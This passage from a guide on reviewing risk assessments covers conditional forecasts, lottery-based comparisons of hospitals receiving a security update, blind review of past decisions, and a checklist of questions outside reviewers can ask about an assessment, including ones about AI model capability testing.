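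The remedy is to write two forecasts, one for each response. "If fewer than half of hospitals install the update by June, there is a 40 per cent chance that an attack closes one this year; if more than 90 per cent do, the chance is 5 per cent." The group then scores whichever forecast had its condition met. The other stays untested, so this alone cannot show that the update lowered the risk. To show that, the group needs a comparison with hospitals that did not get the same help. If the government can assist only 100 of 200 hospitals in the first year, it could choose them by lottery and compare the two halves. Some officials will dislike a lottery, and they would be right to help the most exposed hospitals without one. For the rest, a lottery is as fair as any other way of deciding who goes first, and it is the only one that gives a reliable comparison.

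### Reviewing decisions

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result, even though luck can make a good decision fail or a reckless one succeed. A fair review therefore needs a file from the time of the decision, containing the options, the forecasts, the choice and the reasons. People who took no part in the decision read the file with the outcome removed and write down what they would have done before they learn what happened.

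The most important question for reviewers is whether the assessment changed any decisions. Suppose a group contributed to 20 decisions, and officials would have chosen the same option in 16 of them without its work. The reviewers can concentrate on the other four. If the group's work seems to have improved three of those, the group is worth its budget. If officials ignored a finding, as the NRC did with small leaks, the reviewers should trace how far it got.

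The 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and its broad release would be a good case to study. A reviewer would want to know how many flaws the 20 or so partners fixed in that time, which test result persuaded officials to lift the limit, and what officials would have done if the result had been different, but the government has published none of this.

### A checklist for outsiders

An outside reviewer may have no clearance and only a day to spend. The questions below can be answered without secret details, and a cleared auditor can confirm the answers. An assessment that does badly on the rows about tracing, second estimates and shared failures may still be good enough to rank one risk above another, but nobody should rely on its totals.

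| Ask | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- |
| Which decision was this for, and what finding would have changed it? | No finding would have |
| How often did the test detect the ability in models known to have it? | Nobody has tried |
| Which version of the model did testers use, with what tools, budget and safeguards? | The report gives only the model's name |
| Can you trace one number in the summary back to its source? | The trail ends at "expert judgement", with no reasons |
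| How far apart were two separate estimates? | There was only one, or the gap is wider than the stated range |
| What happens to the total if several defences fail for the same reason? | The analysts multiplied the figures and moved on |
| Which scenarios did the group leave out, and why? | There is no list |
| How have its past forecasts scored against a simple rule? | It shows only its successes |
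| Which near misses have occurred since the last assessment, and what changed as a result? | It knows of none |
| Do the uncertainty and the dissent in the main text also appear in the summary? | The summary is more confident than the evidence |
| Who chose the reviewers, and where are the replies to their criticisms? | The group chose them and has not replied |
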